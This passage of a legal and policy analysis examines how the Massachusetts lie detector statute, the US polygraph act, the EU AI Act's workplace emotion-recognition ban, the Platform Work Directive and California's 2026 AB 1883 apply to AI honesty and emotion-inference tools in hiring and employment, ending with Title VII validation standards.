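Capability is the worst criterion for deciding whether a test is a lie detector. A good measure of reliability probably carries some information about honesty, because personality-based integrity tests seem largely to measure conscientiousness, which includes dependability. Courts using this criterion would therefore have to treat many personality tests as lie detectors, but not a worthless test that a vendor sold as one. The word "purporting" suggests the opposite. The judge in *Saint Cyr* rejected capability as sufficient, and the judge's IQ example implies that it is not necessary either.

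Marketing claims are the easiest to prove, because applicants can find them on a website or application form, and the easiest to change. The Employer Handbook advised employers not to describe a workstyle test as verifying truthfulness, which an employer could do without changing any of the test's questions. The ruling in *Korn* may encourage employers to tell applicants less. Amazon's warning probably deterred some cheating and let applicants know that Amazon was checking their answers. A cautious company might now run the same checks without mentioning them.

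The reading that best fits the statute, and the one a federal judge adopted in *Saint Cyr*, depends on the employer's purpose in using the tool. Under this reading, the same score can be lawful for one employer and unlawful for another. That is awkward for a vendor that sells to both, but sensible if the aim is to stop employers from judging honesty by machine. Marketing claims remain useful evidence of purpose. An employer's request that a vendor include integrity among its criteria is clearer evidence than a brochure, although an applicant would rarely see the request.

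The statute does not specify whose purpose counts. It covers a test that someone operates for the forbidden purpose and a test whose results an examiner uses for that purpose. Because the vendor scores recorded interviews, an applicant could argue that the vendor's purpose is enough, which would make its advertising much more important. The judge in *Saint Cyr* considered only JPMorgan's purpose.

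A tool that scores only reliability is probably legal in Massachusetts unless the employer wants to use it to judge honesty. Amazon's questionnaire included statements about reliability, but Korn's claim depended on the warning about fabricated answers.

### Whether the federal Act covers such software

Applicants in other states would need a different law, and the obvious candidate is the federal Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988. The law firm Parker Poe thought the Act might give applicants a claim when AI software excludes them over the accuracy of the information they provide. A claim that broad would fail, because it would also cover an employer that checks an applicant's stated degree against university records, which is not a lie detector test.

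In Hinkle's account, the polygraph's promoters claimed to read desirable traits, above all honesty, from the body's reactions. Written integrity tests replaced the polygraph, and vendors later adapted those tests for computers. They then added analysis of tone of voice and facial movement in video interviews, and so returned to judging character from the body. Hinkle argued that these interviews raise the old objections of weak science and invasion of privacy again, and that they violate the Act's express prohibitions.

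Most legal scholars had approached hiring software through discrimination law, but Hinkle thought the 1988 Act offered applicants more. One clear advantage is that an employer accused of using a lie detector gains nothing by showing that the software treats every group equally. The Labor Department's 2024 bulletin by Looman also supports applying the Act to software that claims to detect lies. According to the National Law Review's *Understanding the DOL's Field Assistance Bulletin No. 2024-1*, AI used to detect truthfulness must comply with the Act and its limited exemptions. Since the exemptions for private employers cover only the polygraph, AI lie detection could not qualify for them. But the bulletin is guidance to the department's field staff, so a later administration can withdraw it without asking Congress.

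Hinkle's argument faces several obstacles:

- **Similarity.** Unlike the Massachusetts law, the federal Act requires a device to be "similar" to those it names, and a judge who reads the list as narrowly as Judge Manion did in *Veazey* could exclude interview software.
- **Purpose.** The federal definition also depends on whether someone uses the device or its results to give an opinion on honesty. An applicant with no more evidence than Saint Cyr had would probably lose for the same reason.
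- **Words.** The department's rules exclude written and oral honesty tests. Amazon's questionnaire, which survived a motion to dismiss in Massachusetts, would almost certainly fall outside the federal Act.
- **Changes in the software.** HireVue's main assessments now score only a transcript, so Hinkle's comparison with the polygraph no longer describes them well. The Act's three-year limit on lawsuits also rules out claims over interviews from 2021.

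The argument remains strongest against voice stress analysis, which the department's rules already treat as lie detection. It also applies to products that openly claim to detect lies from a face. Vendors that score "communication" or "adaptability" from a transcript face much less legal risk.

No court appears to have decided whether the federal Act covers AI interview software, though a case that settled early could have attracted little attention. Lawyers have a financial reason to prefer Massachusetts law, which sets a minimum award that the federal Act lacks. That minimum makes a class action worthwhile even if nobody can prove that a test cost them a job.

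## The EU ban on inferring emotions at work, in force since February 2025

The prohibitions in the EU's AI Act were among its first rules to take effect, on February 2, 2025. One of them, Article 5(1)(f), prohibits companies and public bodies from selling, supplying or using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It has no exception for workers who consent or for accurate software.

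The article is a single sentence, and most of the detail on how to interpret it comes from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), published two days after the ban took effect. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably follow them until the Court rules.

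### Emotions, expressions and physical states

Under the ban, vendors may not market AI for inferring workers' emotions, and employers may not use it. A company may sell emotion analysis software to advertisers, but an employer that uses the same software on staff breaks the law. Unlike the US polygraph act, the ban has no general exemption for government employers, although the AI Act as a whole does not apply to systems used only for national security or defence.

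The software must also be an AI system, which roughly means that it works out from its input how to produce an output such as a prediction. Programs that only follow rules written by people do not count. A sensor that beeped whenever skin conductance passed a fixed level would probably fall outside the ban, but most emotion software would not. Affectiva's software, for example, uses a preset formula for emotions but detects facial movements with neural networks.

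Recital 18 of the Act gives examples of emotions, including happiness, sadness, anger, embarrassment, contempt and satisfaction. The Commission treats the list as open-ended and warns that a vendor cannot avoid the ban by claiming to detect an angry "attitude" instead of anger.

Pain and fatigue are not emotions under the recital because they are physical states. Software may therefore warn a drowsy pilot or truck driver. The distinction is harder to apply to boredom, which the Commission treats as something employers may not normally measure. A yawn or a drooping eyelid could be a sign of fatigue or boredom, so a camera's legality may depend on which state its maker says it detects.

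The ban applies to inferring feelings, not to detecting expressions. A broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera, but it may not use AI to infer that they are happy. Software that infers anger at customers from an employee's frown or lack of a smile also breaks the rule.

The distinction between detecting expressions and inferring emotions fits the research well, since software detects smiles much more reliably than the feelings behind them, but it protects workers less well. A shop could apparently score its cashiers on how often they smile, which some of them might find as intrusive as a happiness score. The shop would have a weaker legal case if a manager used the count to find unhappy staff, because the recital permits the detection of expressions "unless they are used for identifying or inferring emotions".

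### Why text falls outside

The ban does not mention biometric data, but the Commission limits it to inferences from such data to match Article 3(39), which defines an emotion recognition system as one for "identifying or inferring emotions or intentions" from biometric data. On this reading, the ban covers an employer's use of software that infers frustration from the way someone types, but not from the words they type.

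The AI Act's definition of biometric data, unlike the GDPR's, includes data that cannot identify anyone. Gait, eye movements, heartbeats and brain signals can all count. European workers therefore avoid the argument over identification that arose in the Illinois cases.

But the ban does not cover text, which leaves a large gap. An employer could use software to rate employees' moods from their emails, though it would still have to comply with the GDPR and national employment law. Text may also be the more informative source, as HireVue found.

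A court could reject the Commission's reading, because the ban's wording covers any AI that infers emotions at work and an employer has the same power over a worker whichever data it analyses. But the legislators' scientific doubts in recital 44 are about how people express emotions in different cultures and situations, which applies more to faces and voices than to emails. The Commission can also reasonably argue that the ban should be read consistently with the Act's general definition of emotion recognition systems, which is limited to biometric data.

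### Workers, applicants and customers

The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly. It includes shops, cars, building sites and video calls, and it covers contractors, trainees, volunteers and self-employed people as well as employees. Employers also may not use emotion recognition during recruitment or probation. The article does not mention applicants, but the Commission reasons that they face the same imbalance of power. Recital 44, which refers to "situations related to the workplace", supports this.

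A call centre may not use webcams or voice analysis to track its employees' anger, but it may analyse customers' voices, for example to help staff cope with angry callers. A supermarket may not use cameras to track how happy its staff are, but the ban does not stop it from using cameras to look for customers who seem about to commit a robbery, provided that it does not track employees and has sufficient safeguards.

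The ban is harder to apply to software that analyses both sides of a phone call. Budapest Bank, for example, estimated callers' emotions and also used its call analysis to rate staff. A bank that did this today and inferred only callers' emotions could argue that the ban did not apply, even though an employee's rating might depend on how angry the callers sounded. If the software also scored the employee's tone for irritation, the bank would be breaking the ban. Employers that buy such tools will need to know whether the software separates the two voices.

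The Commission allows one use of emotion recognition on employees that is neither medical nor related to safety. A call centre may use it for an employee's personal training if the human resources department never sees the results and they cannot affect assessment, promotion or anything else in the employment relationship. The Act does not contain this exception, so an employer that uses it relies on a non-binding document. Software that monitors the emotional tone of video calls among colleagues breaks the ban, even if the employer wants to prevent conflict.

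The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear whether the ban covers software that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer how participants feel. In the Commission's examples from education, a university may track students' eyes during an online exam to catch cheating, but it breaks the ban if the same system also detects anxiety. By the same reasoning, an employer that used the emotion feature of a transcription tool would presumably break the ban too. It is less clear whether owning the tool with that feature switched off would be a violation.

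The Commission also considers systems that scan employees incidentally to be outside the ban, as long as the systems are not aimed at employees, the operator takes steps to avoid screening them, and the employees suffer no adverse effects. For example, cameras that detect aggression in a stadium crowd will inevitably scan the security guards too.

### How narrowly the exceptions apply

A vendor could describe almost any emotion monitoring as good for workers' health, but Recital 44 limits the ban's exception to systems marketed "strictly" for medical or safety reasons, and the Commission takes the same approach. A system for therapeutic use must be a medical device with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU requirements. An employer may use emotion recognition to help an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions, for instance, but not to measure motivation or job satisfaction.

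The Commission also rules out systems that detect burnout or depression at work. This is a drawback of the ban, because an accurate early warning could help some people. But the worker would have to trust the employer with the result, and someone flagged as close to burnout might lose a promotion.

The ban's safety exception covers threats to life and health, not to property. An employer therefore cannot justify emotion recognition as a way to catch thieves or fraudsters, which was the main reason US employers gave for using the polygraph. An employer may measure stress or poor concentration if these would create a specific danger, for example when someone works with dangerous machinery or chemicals, but may not use the data to assess the person's work.

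Even a legitimate medical or safety use must be necessary and proportionate to that purpose, not merely convenient for the employer. The employer has to consider less intrusive alternatives and limit how long it uses the system and on whom. The Commission suggests obtaining a written expert opinion first. Member states may go further than the Act and ban emotion recognition at work even for medical purposes.

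The European Commission may not have applied its own limits consistently. In 2025 it wrote that general monitoring of stress at work does not qualify for the health or safety exception. Its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treated the example of monitoring police officers' fatigue or stress through wearable sensors or facial analysis as falling within that exception. The two positions are compatible if the monitoring is limited to dangerous duties, but the draft does not include that condition.

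### Whether the ban covers lie detection

An employer that used AI to judge whether applicants were lying could argue that the ban does not apply, because it covers emotions and honesty is not an emotion. The Act's definition of an emotion recognition system also includes intentions, but legislators left that word out of the ban, and recital 44 refers to detecting people's "emotional state". Because fines can reach 7% of a company's turnover, a court may hesitate to extend the ban beyond its wording.

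The structure of the Act also helps the employer. Its list of high-risk AI has an entry for emotion recognition systems and separate entries for polygraphs "and similar tools" used by police or by border and migration authorities. The separate entries would add little if lie detection were simply a kind of emotion recognition. The Commission wrote in its 2026 draft that the two have different purposes, since a polygraph infers deception while emotion recognition infers states such as sadness or anger.

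But the separate entries concern only public authorities, so they do not imply that employers may use such tools. The Commission has noted that a system can count as both lie detection and emotion recognition, because "fear may serve as a proxy" for lying. A police tool of this kind would be high risk for two reasons. If an employer used one, it could be banned, since the ban prevails when a workplace system is both prohibited and high risk.

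This argument covers a large share of lie detection technology, since the polygraph and voice stress analysis both depend on a liar's fear or stress. An employer that used AI for either would be inferring an emotion from biometric data to judge honesty. The Commission's 2025 guidelines mention lie detectors as a police use of emotion recognition. Excluding theft and fraud from the safety exception would also have had little point if employers could infer emotions to find thieves anyway.

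The Commission also reads the ban as covering "emotions or intentions". This gives workers a second argument, because lying involves an intention to mislead. The employer could reply that "intentions" more naturally means what a person plans to do next, such as start a fight. The Commission's reading is also open to challenge, because legislators used "intentions" in the definition but not in the ban.

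The ban is hardest to apply to software that never names an emotion. DecepGPT and DeceptionX return a verdict on deception, and a vendor could say that no step in the system identifies fear. It might be impossible to tell whether the model had learned to rely implicitly on signs of fear. EMMR, by contrast, uses emotion as an explicit step towards its personality scores, including Honesty-Humility, so an employer that used it on applicants would be inferring their emotions. If courts looked only for a named emotion, vendors would have a reason to build systems whose reasoning is harder to inspect.

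| Tool an employer might use | Does the ban apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Polygraph with charts that a human examiner reads | No | No AI system |
| AI that infers fear from a voice and reports possible lies | Very probably | It infers an emotion from biometric data |
| AI that labels video answers truthful or deceptive directly | Disputed | It names no emotion, but may infer an intention to mislead |
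| AI that scores a written or transcribed answer for honesty | Probably not | It does not use biometric data |

The worker has the stronger argument when AI infers fear or stress. If the system classifies honesty directly, the outcome depends on whether the Court of Justice accepts the Commission's reading of "intentions" or examines how the system produces its result. Either way, the EU ban protects workers less completely against lie detectors than the Massachusetts statute, which also covers written tests and traditional polygraphs. EU workers have to rely on the GDPR and national law against tools outside the ban.

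### What applies outside the ban

Emotion recognition that the ban does not cover is high risk under the Act, whether a company uses it on customers, concertgoers or players testing a video game. AI for recruiting and managing workers is also high risk, even if it does not infer emotions. The high-risk classification does not prohibit a system, but its developers and users must meet extra requirements, including on accuracy.

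The Commission's 2026 draft classifies a system as high risk if it scores applicants' written or spoken answers and ranks them for the next stage, which is close to what HireVue now sells. A tool that matches applicants to jobs using data on their "cognitive, social and emotional competencies" is also high risk. An employer may assess a competency because it is a lasting skill rather than a passing feeling, but may not do so by inferring the applicant's emotions from a video. An interview tool that scored the content of answers and also inferred excitement from the voice would be illegal, whatever safeguards it had.

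A system keeps its classification even if a recruiter reviews each score, so the Act is stricter on this point than the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor tasks, such as scheduling interviews or checking a professional licence against a register. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so most tools that infer personality would remain high risk.

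These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation amending the AI Act, postponed the high-risk rules for emotion recognition, hiring tools and polygraph-like tools by 16 months. It took effect on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It did not postpone the duty to tell people when they are exposed to an emotion recognition system. That duty has applied since August 2, according to the law firm COBALT.

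| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education | February 2, 2025 |
| Duty to tell people exposed to an emotion recognition system | August 2, 2026 |
| High-risk rules for emotion recognition, hiring tools and police or border lie detectors | December 2, 2027 (originally August 2, 2026) |

Until December 2027, a call centre that analyses customers' emotions has to tell them but does not have to meet the high-risk requirements. An employer that scores transcripts has neither duty under these rules, because its software does not recognise emotions from biometric data. The GDPR still applies to both. The Commission published its draft on high-risk systems on May 19, 2026, and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The Commission could still change the passage on lie detectors.

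### Enforcement to December 2026

A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. The 7% figure is higher once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €700 million. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the same maximum for two bans on sexual images and child abuse material that legislators added to the same article, effective December 2, 2026.

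National authorities enforce the ban, but none appears to have announced a decision against an employer for inferring emotions. The Dutch data protection authority asked for public comments on the ban in October 2024, before it took effect, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. In *Prohibited practices*, Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur) tells companies that whether a practice is illegal depends on the facts of each case.

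Denmark has gone further. In September 2026 its Agency for Digital Government announced that it had completed its first inspections for prohibited AI practices, including in the telemarketing industry (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). Telemarketing companies record their calls and may have a commercial interest in how staff sound, so it makes sense to inspect them for emotion software. But the inspectors may have been looking for other practices the Act prohibits, such as manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerable people, which are at least as relevant to selling by phone.

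The lack of decisions does not show that employers are complying, because a worker may not know that software is analysing their voice, and an authority cannot easily find out without inspecting the employer. People can complain to the national authority, but the Act does not give them a minimum award of damages of the kind that attracts lawyers to cases in Illinois and Massachusetts. A ban can still work without fines if vendors withdraw their products or large employers refuse to buy them, but nobody seems to have measured how often either has happened.

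### Platform workers

A second EU law, the Platform Work Directive of 2024, prohibits work platforms such as Uber and Bolt from processing data on workers' emotional or psychological state, as Haász (2026) notes in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and the prohibition covers both employees and the self-employed.

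The directive's rule on emotions applies to platforms' automated monitoring and decision-making systems and is wider than the AI Act's ban in three ways. It also covers non-biometric data, so a platform may not have software rate a courier's mood from messages to customer support. It covers psychological as well as emotional states, which probably includes stress and might include an intention to deceive. And it has no exception for medical or safety reasons, so a platform would have difficulty legally checking drivers' messages for signs of suicidal thoughts.

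The directive also gives workers a right to information about automated systems and to human review of significant decisions (The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers' status with sweeping new directive* (2026)). These rights could help platform workers discover that a platform is scoring their mood, which is harder for ordinary employees to find out.

Unlike the AI Act, a directive generally gives people no rights against a private company until their government passes a law to implement it. Governments had until December 2, 2026, to do so, but only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to Haász. In *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) had counted three countries the day before, without Lithuania, and found that about half of the remaining 24 were debating legislation.

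Haász reports that around ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic already met parts of the directive. Malta and Cyprus have laws that give platform workers employment status, but that status is separate from the rule on emotional data, so workers there may still lack that protection.

The Czech government published a draft law with key provisions due to take effect on January 1, 2027 (Szabová, 2026, *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive*). In Germany, the Bundesrat, which represents the states, was still asking the federal government for a draft bill shortly before the deadline (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026, *Employees without Employers*). Bronowicka and Kocher write about food delivery and want couriers to work directly for the platforms, not for subcontractors.

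Countries that missed the deadline risk fines, and on December 2 the Commission urged them to implement the directive "swiftly, fully and effectively". Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* that unions fear some governments will use the process to weaken existing labour law. In the meantime, a courier in Germany can rely on the AI Act's ban if their platform analyses the mood of their voice, but has to rely on the GDPR if it analyses the mood of their messages.

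## California's 2026 ban on emotion inference and neural data collection at work

California's Assembly Bill 1883, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, adds sections 1580 to 1583 to the state's Labor Code. Its ban on emotion inference is wider than the EU's in one respect, because it covers emotions inferred from any kind of data, including what employees write. The text sets no start date, so the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for California laws signed the year before, as *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* explains. Newsom signed three related laws the same day, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). They require human oversight of automated firing decisions, add AI to mass layoff notices and restrict surveillance in workplace bathrooms.

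### The two banned uses

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), prohibits employers from using AI surveillance tools on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state" or for collecting neural data from the central or peripheral nervous system.

A "workplace surveillance tool" is almost anything that collects employees' data, communications, biometrics or behaviour other than by a person watching directly. Cameras, microphones, time trackers and location trackers qualify, but a supervisor who decides that someone looks unhappy does not break the law. The tool must also use AI, which the law defines much as the EU does, so the ban does not cover a device that follows only fixed rules.

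ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the ban as covering emotions predicted from biometric data, but the law's text has no such limit. An employer that uses AI to identify frustrated workers from their messages would break California's law, whereas the European Commission limits the EU ban to biometric data. An employer could probably still measure the mood of a whole department, since the law refers to "an individual's" emotional state. But software that scores each person before averaging the scores would make the banned inference when it scores each person.

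The word "individual" also leaves unclear whether the ban covers inferences about customers. A call centre might use software that records its agents' calls but infers only the callers' anger. The ban could apply because the agents are employees, the software collects their communications, and the caller is an individual. The call centre could argue that it uses the software on callers, not on its agents. The EU ban more clearly excludes customers.

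Unlike the federal polygraph act, the law applies to state and local government as well as private firms. It also covers small businesses. California's consumer privacy law already gives workers some rights over their data, but only at for-profit companies that have more than $25 million in annual revenue or meet certain other thresholds.

Employers have one specific exemption, which covers developing aircraft and developing products or services for national security, military, space or defence purposes. It applies only where the tool is reasonably necessary to comply with a federal statute, regulation or binding contract.

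### How legislators narrowed the bill

The bill's author, Assembly member Isaac Bryan, had introduced a broader bill in 2025, which failed in the Assembly Appropriations Committee. It would have required employers to give 30 days' notice before introducing a surveillance tool. It would also have barred them from inferring many traits, from immigration status to political beliefs, which Proskauer's *Somebody's Watching Me* lists. Bryan's 2026 bill left out the notice requirement but still covered much more than emotions. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) reproduces its successive versions.

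| Version (2026) | Main banned uses | Who was protected | Could workers sue under the bill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 12 | Emotion, face and gait recognition; neural data collection; inferring protected traits or activities | Employees and independent contractors | Yes |
| April 13 | Inferences about emotions or from gait; neural data collection; inferring protected traits or activities; most face recognition | Employees and independent contractors | Yes |
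| May 18 | As before, but face recognition only for inferences used to fire or discipline | Employees and independent contractors | Yes |
| July 2 | AI tools *capable of* inferring emotions or collecting neural data | Employees and independent contractors | Yes |
| August 13 | As before | Employees | No |
| August 21 (final) | AI tools used *for* inferring emotions or collecting neural data | Employees | No |

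The February version of the bill defined emotion recognition as using AI to analyse biometric data and physical state, such as facial expressions, tone of voice and skin conductance. Bryan removed that definition in April, which is why the final law also covers emotion inference from text.

The change from "capable of" to "for" in August matters at least as much. A general-purpose chatbot can guess a writer's mood from an email, so under the July wording an employer might have broken the law by using one on staff messages for any reason. Under the final wording, legality seems to depend on the employer's purpose, as it did for the Massachusetts judge in the JPMorgan case. The legislators' summary for the Assembly's last vote still described the ban as covering tools "capable of" inferring emotions, which could mislead a court that used it to interpret the law.

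The Assembly first passed the bill 52 to 12 in May. The Senate passed the narrower version 28 to 9 on August 28, and the Assembly accepted the changes 56 to 8 two days later.

### The case for the ban and the objections

In April, an analysis for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 1883* (2026), called the targeted practices "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable". It described products on the market, partly to answer local governments that had said some of the technologies sounded like science fiction. One is SmartCap, a headband that estimates fatigue from brainwaves and is sold to mining companies. The analysis did not resolve whether such tools work as advertised and cited no test of emotion recognition.

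Labor unions, which sponsored the bill, argued more specifically that emotion software might miss cultural differences in expression and label some ways of speaking "aggressive". Their main example was software from Verint, formerly Cogito, that monitored call centre workers for MetLife and Humana. It checked that they sounded happy and receptive, and showed supervisors which workers had received the most suggestions.

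Other supporters objected to monitoring even when it is accurate. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, wrote that how people feel on a given day is part of "what privacy is made of". The Senate's privacy committee cited Cornell research which found that people monitored by AI complained more, were less productive and were more inclined to quit, unless they saw the technology as helping them develop. The research covered AI monitoring in general, so it does not show that emotion inference is worse than other kinds.

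The California Assembly's *AB 1883* (2026) lists several uses that the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups wanted to keep, including tools that detect unsafe driving, identify thieves or flag inappropriate behaviour towards customers. The final law does not restrict most of these tools unless the employer uses them to infer emotions. A camera can detect that a driver is looking at a phone, and a microphone can detect shouting, without inferring that anyone is angry. The groups' objection is stronger for software that flags hostile conversations, because hostility is hard to separate from anger.

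Cities and counties objected that the bill defined surveillance tools so broadly that it covered key fobs and workplace chat. They also feared that it would hamper investigations of fraud and violence, and argued that public employees already had bargaining rights and legal protection against dismissal. The objection to the definition was stronger against earlier versions of the bill. The broad definition does little harm because the law bans only two uses of these tools, and devices such as key fobs don't infer emotions.

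### Enforcement

California's Labor Commissioner can investigate, order temporary measures, issue citations and sue. Public prosecutors can sue too. The penalty is up to $500 for each violation, and a court may also award punitive damages and legal fees.

The law does not define what counts as one violation, so an enforcer might count by employee, by use or by incident. If a call centre monitors 200 agents, the maximum penalty is $100,000 when counted by employee, but $500 if the software counts as one violation. The February version of the bill set the penalty at $500 "per employee for each violation", and legislators deleted "per employee" in April. An employer could cite that deletion to argue against the $100,000 figure, though an enforcer could reply that using the software on each agent is a separate violation.

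The penalties will have little effect unless someone brings a case, and an August amendment allows the Labor Commissioner to enforce the law but no longer requires it. The commissioner's office mostly handles unpaid wages and retaliation, and legislative staff estimated that enforcing the ban would cost it about $2.5 million a year. Newsom leaves office in January, so the next administration will largely decide how much effort to put into enforcement. The law also does not require employers to tell staff what their software infers. A separate 2026 bill that would have required notice of workplace AI tools failed in committee.

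Workers may still be able to sue under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets employees seek civil penalties for Labor Code violations on behalf of themselves, their colleagues and the state. Senators struck the right to sue from the bill but kept a sentence providing that "an employee" may recover the penalty. The Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis mentioned the act as background, and nothing in the new law rules out its use. Employers will probably argue that legislators who deleted one right to sue did not mean to leave another open, although the deleted right was to damages and the remaining sentence concerns penalties.

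### Job applicants and contractors

The law protects employees, defined as "a person employed by an employer", and does not mention job applicants. In August, legislators also removed anyone who controlled "access to work or job opportunities" from the definition of an employer, which would have helped an applicant argue for coverage. An applicant in Brendan Baker's position therefore probably has no claim under this law, even if an interview tool openly scores emotions from the face.

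The apparent lack of protection for applicants is a large gap, since the disputes over HireVue concerned applicants. The Senate labor committee cited HireVue's scoring of applicants' voices as an example of workplace surveillance, although the company had dropped voice analysis in 2021. The European Commission interprets the EU ban as covering recruitment. In California, current employees who record a video interview for a promotion seem to have protection that outside candidates for the same job lack.

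Business groups also got independent contractors removed from the bill. Unlike the EU's platform work rules, the ban does not protect delivery drivers who are genuinely self-employed. It does cover workers supplied by a labor contractor, because the law counts both the contractor and the client company as employers.

### The safety clause

Under section 1581(b), an employer may still use a surveillance tool "to ensure safety", or for any other purpose if the tool falls outside the two bans in subdivision (a). It is unclear whether an employer may infer emotions or collect neural data for safety reasons.

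Earlier versions of the bill allowed safety tools only if they contained no AI that made inferences from emotions or neural data. Legislators removed that condition in July. An employer could argue that they must have meant to create a real exception, since a clause that allows only what is already legal would have no effect. HR Dive reported before the signing that the law would permit surveillance tools to ensure safety, without mentioning any limit.

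The clause may instead cover only tools outside the two bans, which seems to me the slightly better reading. The same amendment replaced the old condition with the words about "subdivision (a)", which look like a shorter way of stating it. Legislators originally added the clause to reassure employers that ordinary cameras would remain legal, so it may always have been a clarification. Still, the wording is poor enough that a court could adopt either reading.

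Without a safety exception, a mining company could not use AI with SmartCap headbands, which measure drivers' brain activity, even if they prevented accidents. It might be able to use a camera that watches for drooping eyelids instead, if fatigue is not an "emotional state", a term the law leaves undefined. With a safety exception, an employer could claim to monitor anger in order to prevent violence. California's clause lacks the EU exception's limits on necessity and on reusing the data.

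### Honesty and the polygraph

The law does not mention honesty, deception or intentions. Software that judges an employee's honesty by detecting fear or stress probably violates it, at least if stress counts as an emotional state. Software that labels an answer true or false without naming an emotion probably does not. Employers in Europe can also argue that such labels fall outside the ban there, but workers can cite the European Commission's view that it extends to intentions. The February version of California's bill would have covered AI that inferred an employee's "emotional and behavioral state" from biometric data, which might have included lying, but that definition was removed in April.

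The new law adds more protection for public employees than for private ones, because the federal polygraph act already bans lie detectors in most private workplaces but exempts government employers. California's older lie detector law also covers only private employers. A county that used AI to detect stress in its employees' voices would now risk a penalty under state law.

The ban on collecting neural data might also reach the polygraph, which records skin conductance. But like California's consumer privacy law, the new law excludes information inferred from nonneural sources, so an employer could argue that the electrodes measure only sweat. A court might well agree, because otherwise an AI fitness band that measures sweat would be a neural device too. Even if skin conductance counted as neural data, a traditional polygraph whose charts an examiner reads would fall outside the ban, because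 it uses no AI. Software that records and scores the charts would be harder to exclude.

### Other states and federal override

California appears to be the first state with a general ban on inferring emotions from employees. Merchant (2026), in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*, called the new laws some of the only AI protections for workers in the country. Legislators in New York and Massachusetts have proposed limits on emotion recognition in workplace monitoring, but neither state appears to have enacted them. The closest laws elsewhere are the consent rules in Illinois and Maryland and the lie detector statutes. California cities and counties may pass stricter rules, although business groups wanted the state to prevent this.

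Federal politicians have tried to limit state regulation of AI in general. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a budget bill provision that would have discouraged states from regulating AI for years. That December President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that California's ban conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. When Newsom signed the ban, he criticised Trump for the lack of comprehensive federal AI regulation. Without a federal AI statute, a challenger would have fewer grounds for claiming a conflict with federal law. The ban's exemption for federally required aircraft and defence work also removes one of the more likely conflicts.

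## What standard of scientific proof these laws demand

California's new ban applies to emotion software even if a good study shows that the software works. The federal polygraph act, the Massachusetts lie detector statute and the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work also apply regardless of accuracy. The biometric laws of Illinois and Texas require consent, however accurate the tool is. Proof that a tool works matters mainly under more general laws on discrimination, disability, advertising and high-risk AI.

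### Job tests and discrimination

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971) the Supreme Court applied it to rules that appear neutral. The company had required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to doing the job well, and both excluded Black workers more often than white workers. The Court held that this was illegal even if the company did not intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this principle disparate impact, and Congress wrote it into the statute in 1991.

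The applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

Under Title VII, an employer doesn't have to prove anything until the applicant shows that the software has a disparate impact. Software that rejected 40% of every group at random would have no disparate impact, so Title VII would never require evidence that it worked.

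In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which explain what evidence an employer needs. As a rule of thumb, they treat a test as having an adverse impact if one group's pass rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's. If 50% of white applicants and 35% of Black applicants pass, the ratio is 70%, so the employer has to validate the test in one of three ways.

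Criterion validation requires data showing that scores predict, or correlate significantly with, important aspects of work behavior. For a theft score, an employer would track new employees and check whether those with high scores steal more often. Content validation requires the test to be a representative sample of the job, such as a typing test for a typist. The Guidelines do not accept it as the main support for tests of personality or judgment, so it could not be the main support for an honesty test. Construct validation requires data showing that the test measures a characteristic that matters for success in the job. An employer would have to show that the score measures dishonesty and, more easily, that dishonesty matters in that job.

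The Guidelines rule out promotional literature and sellers' testimonials as evidence. They also list the documents that each validation method requires. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) counted 34 essential items for criterion validation, 19 for content validation and 25 for construct validation.

Despite the paperwork, the Guidelines set a modest standard of accuracy. They generally require a correlation that is statistically significant at the 5% level. In a study of about 175 employees, a correlation of 0.15 would be enough, which is the lower of the two published estimates of the correlation between integrity tests and job performance.

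### The federal retreat from disparate impact

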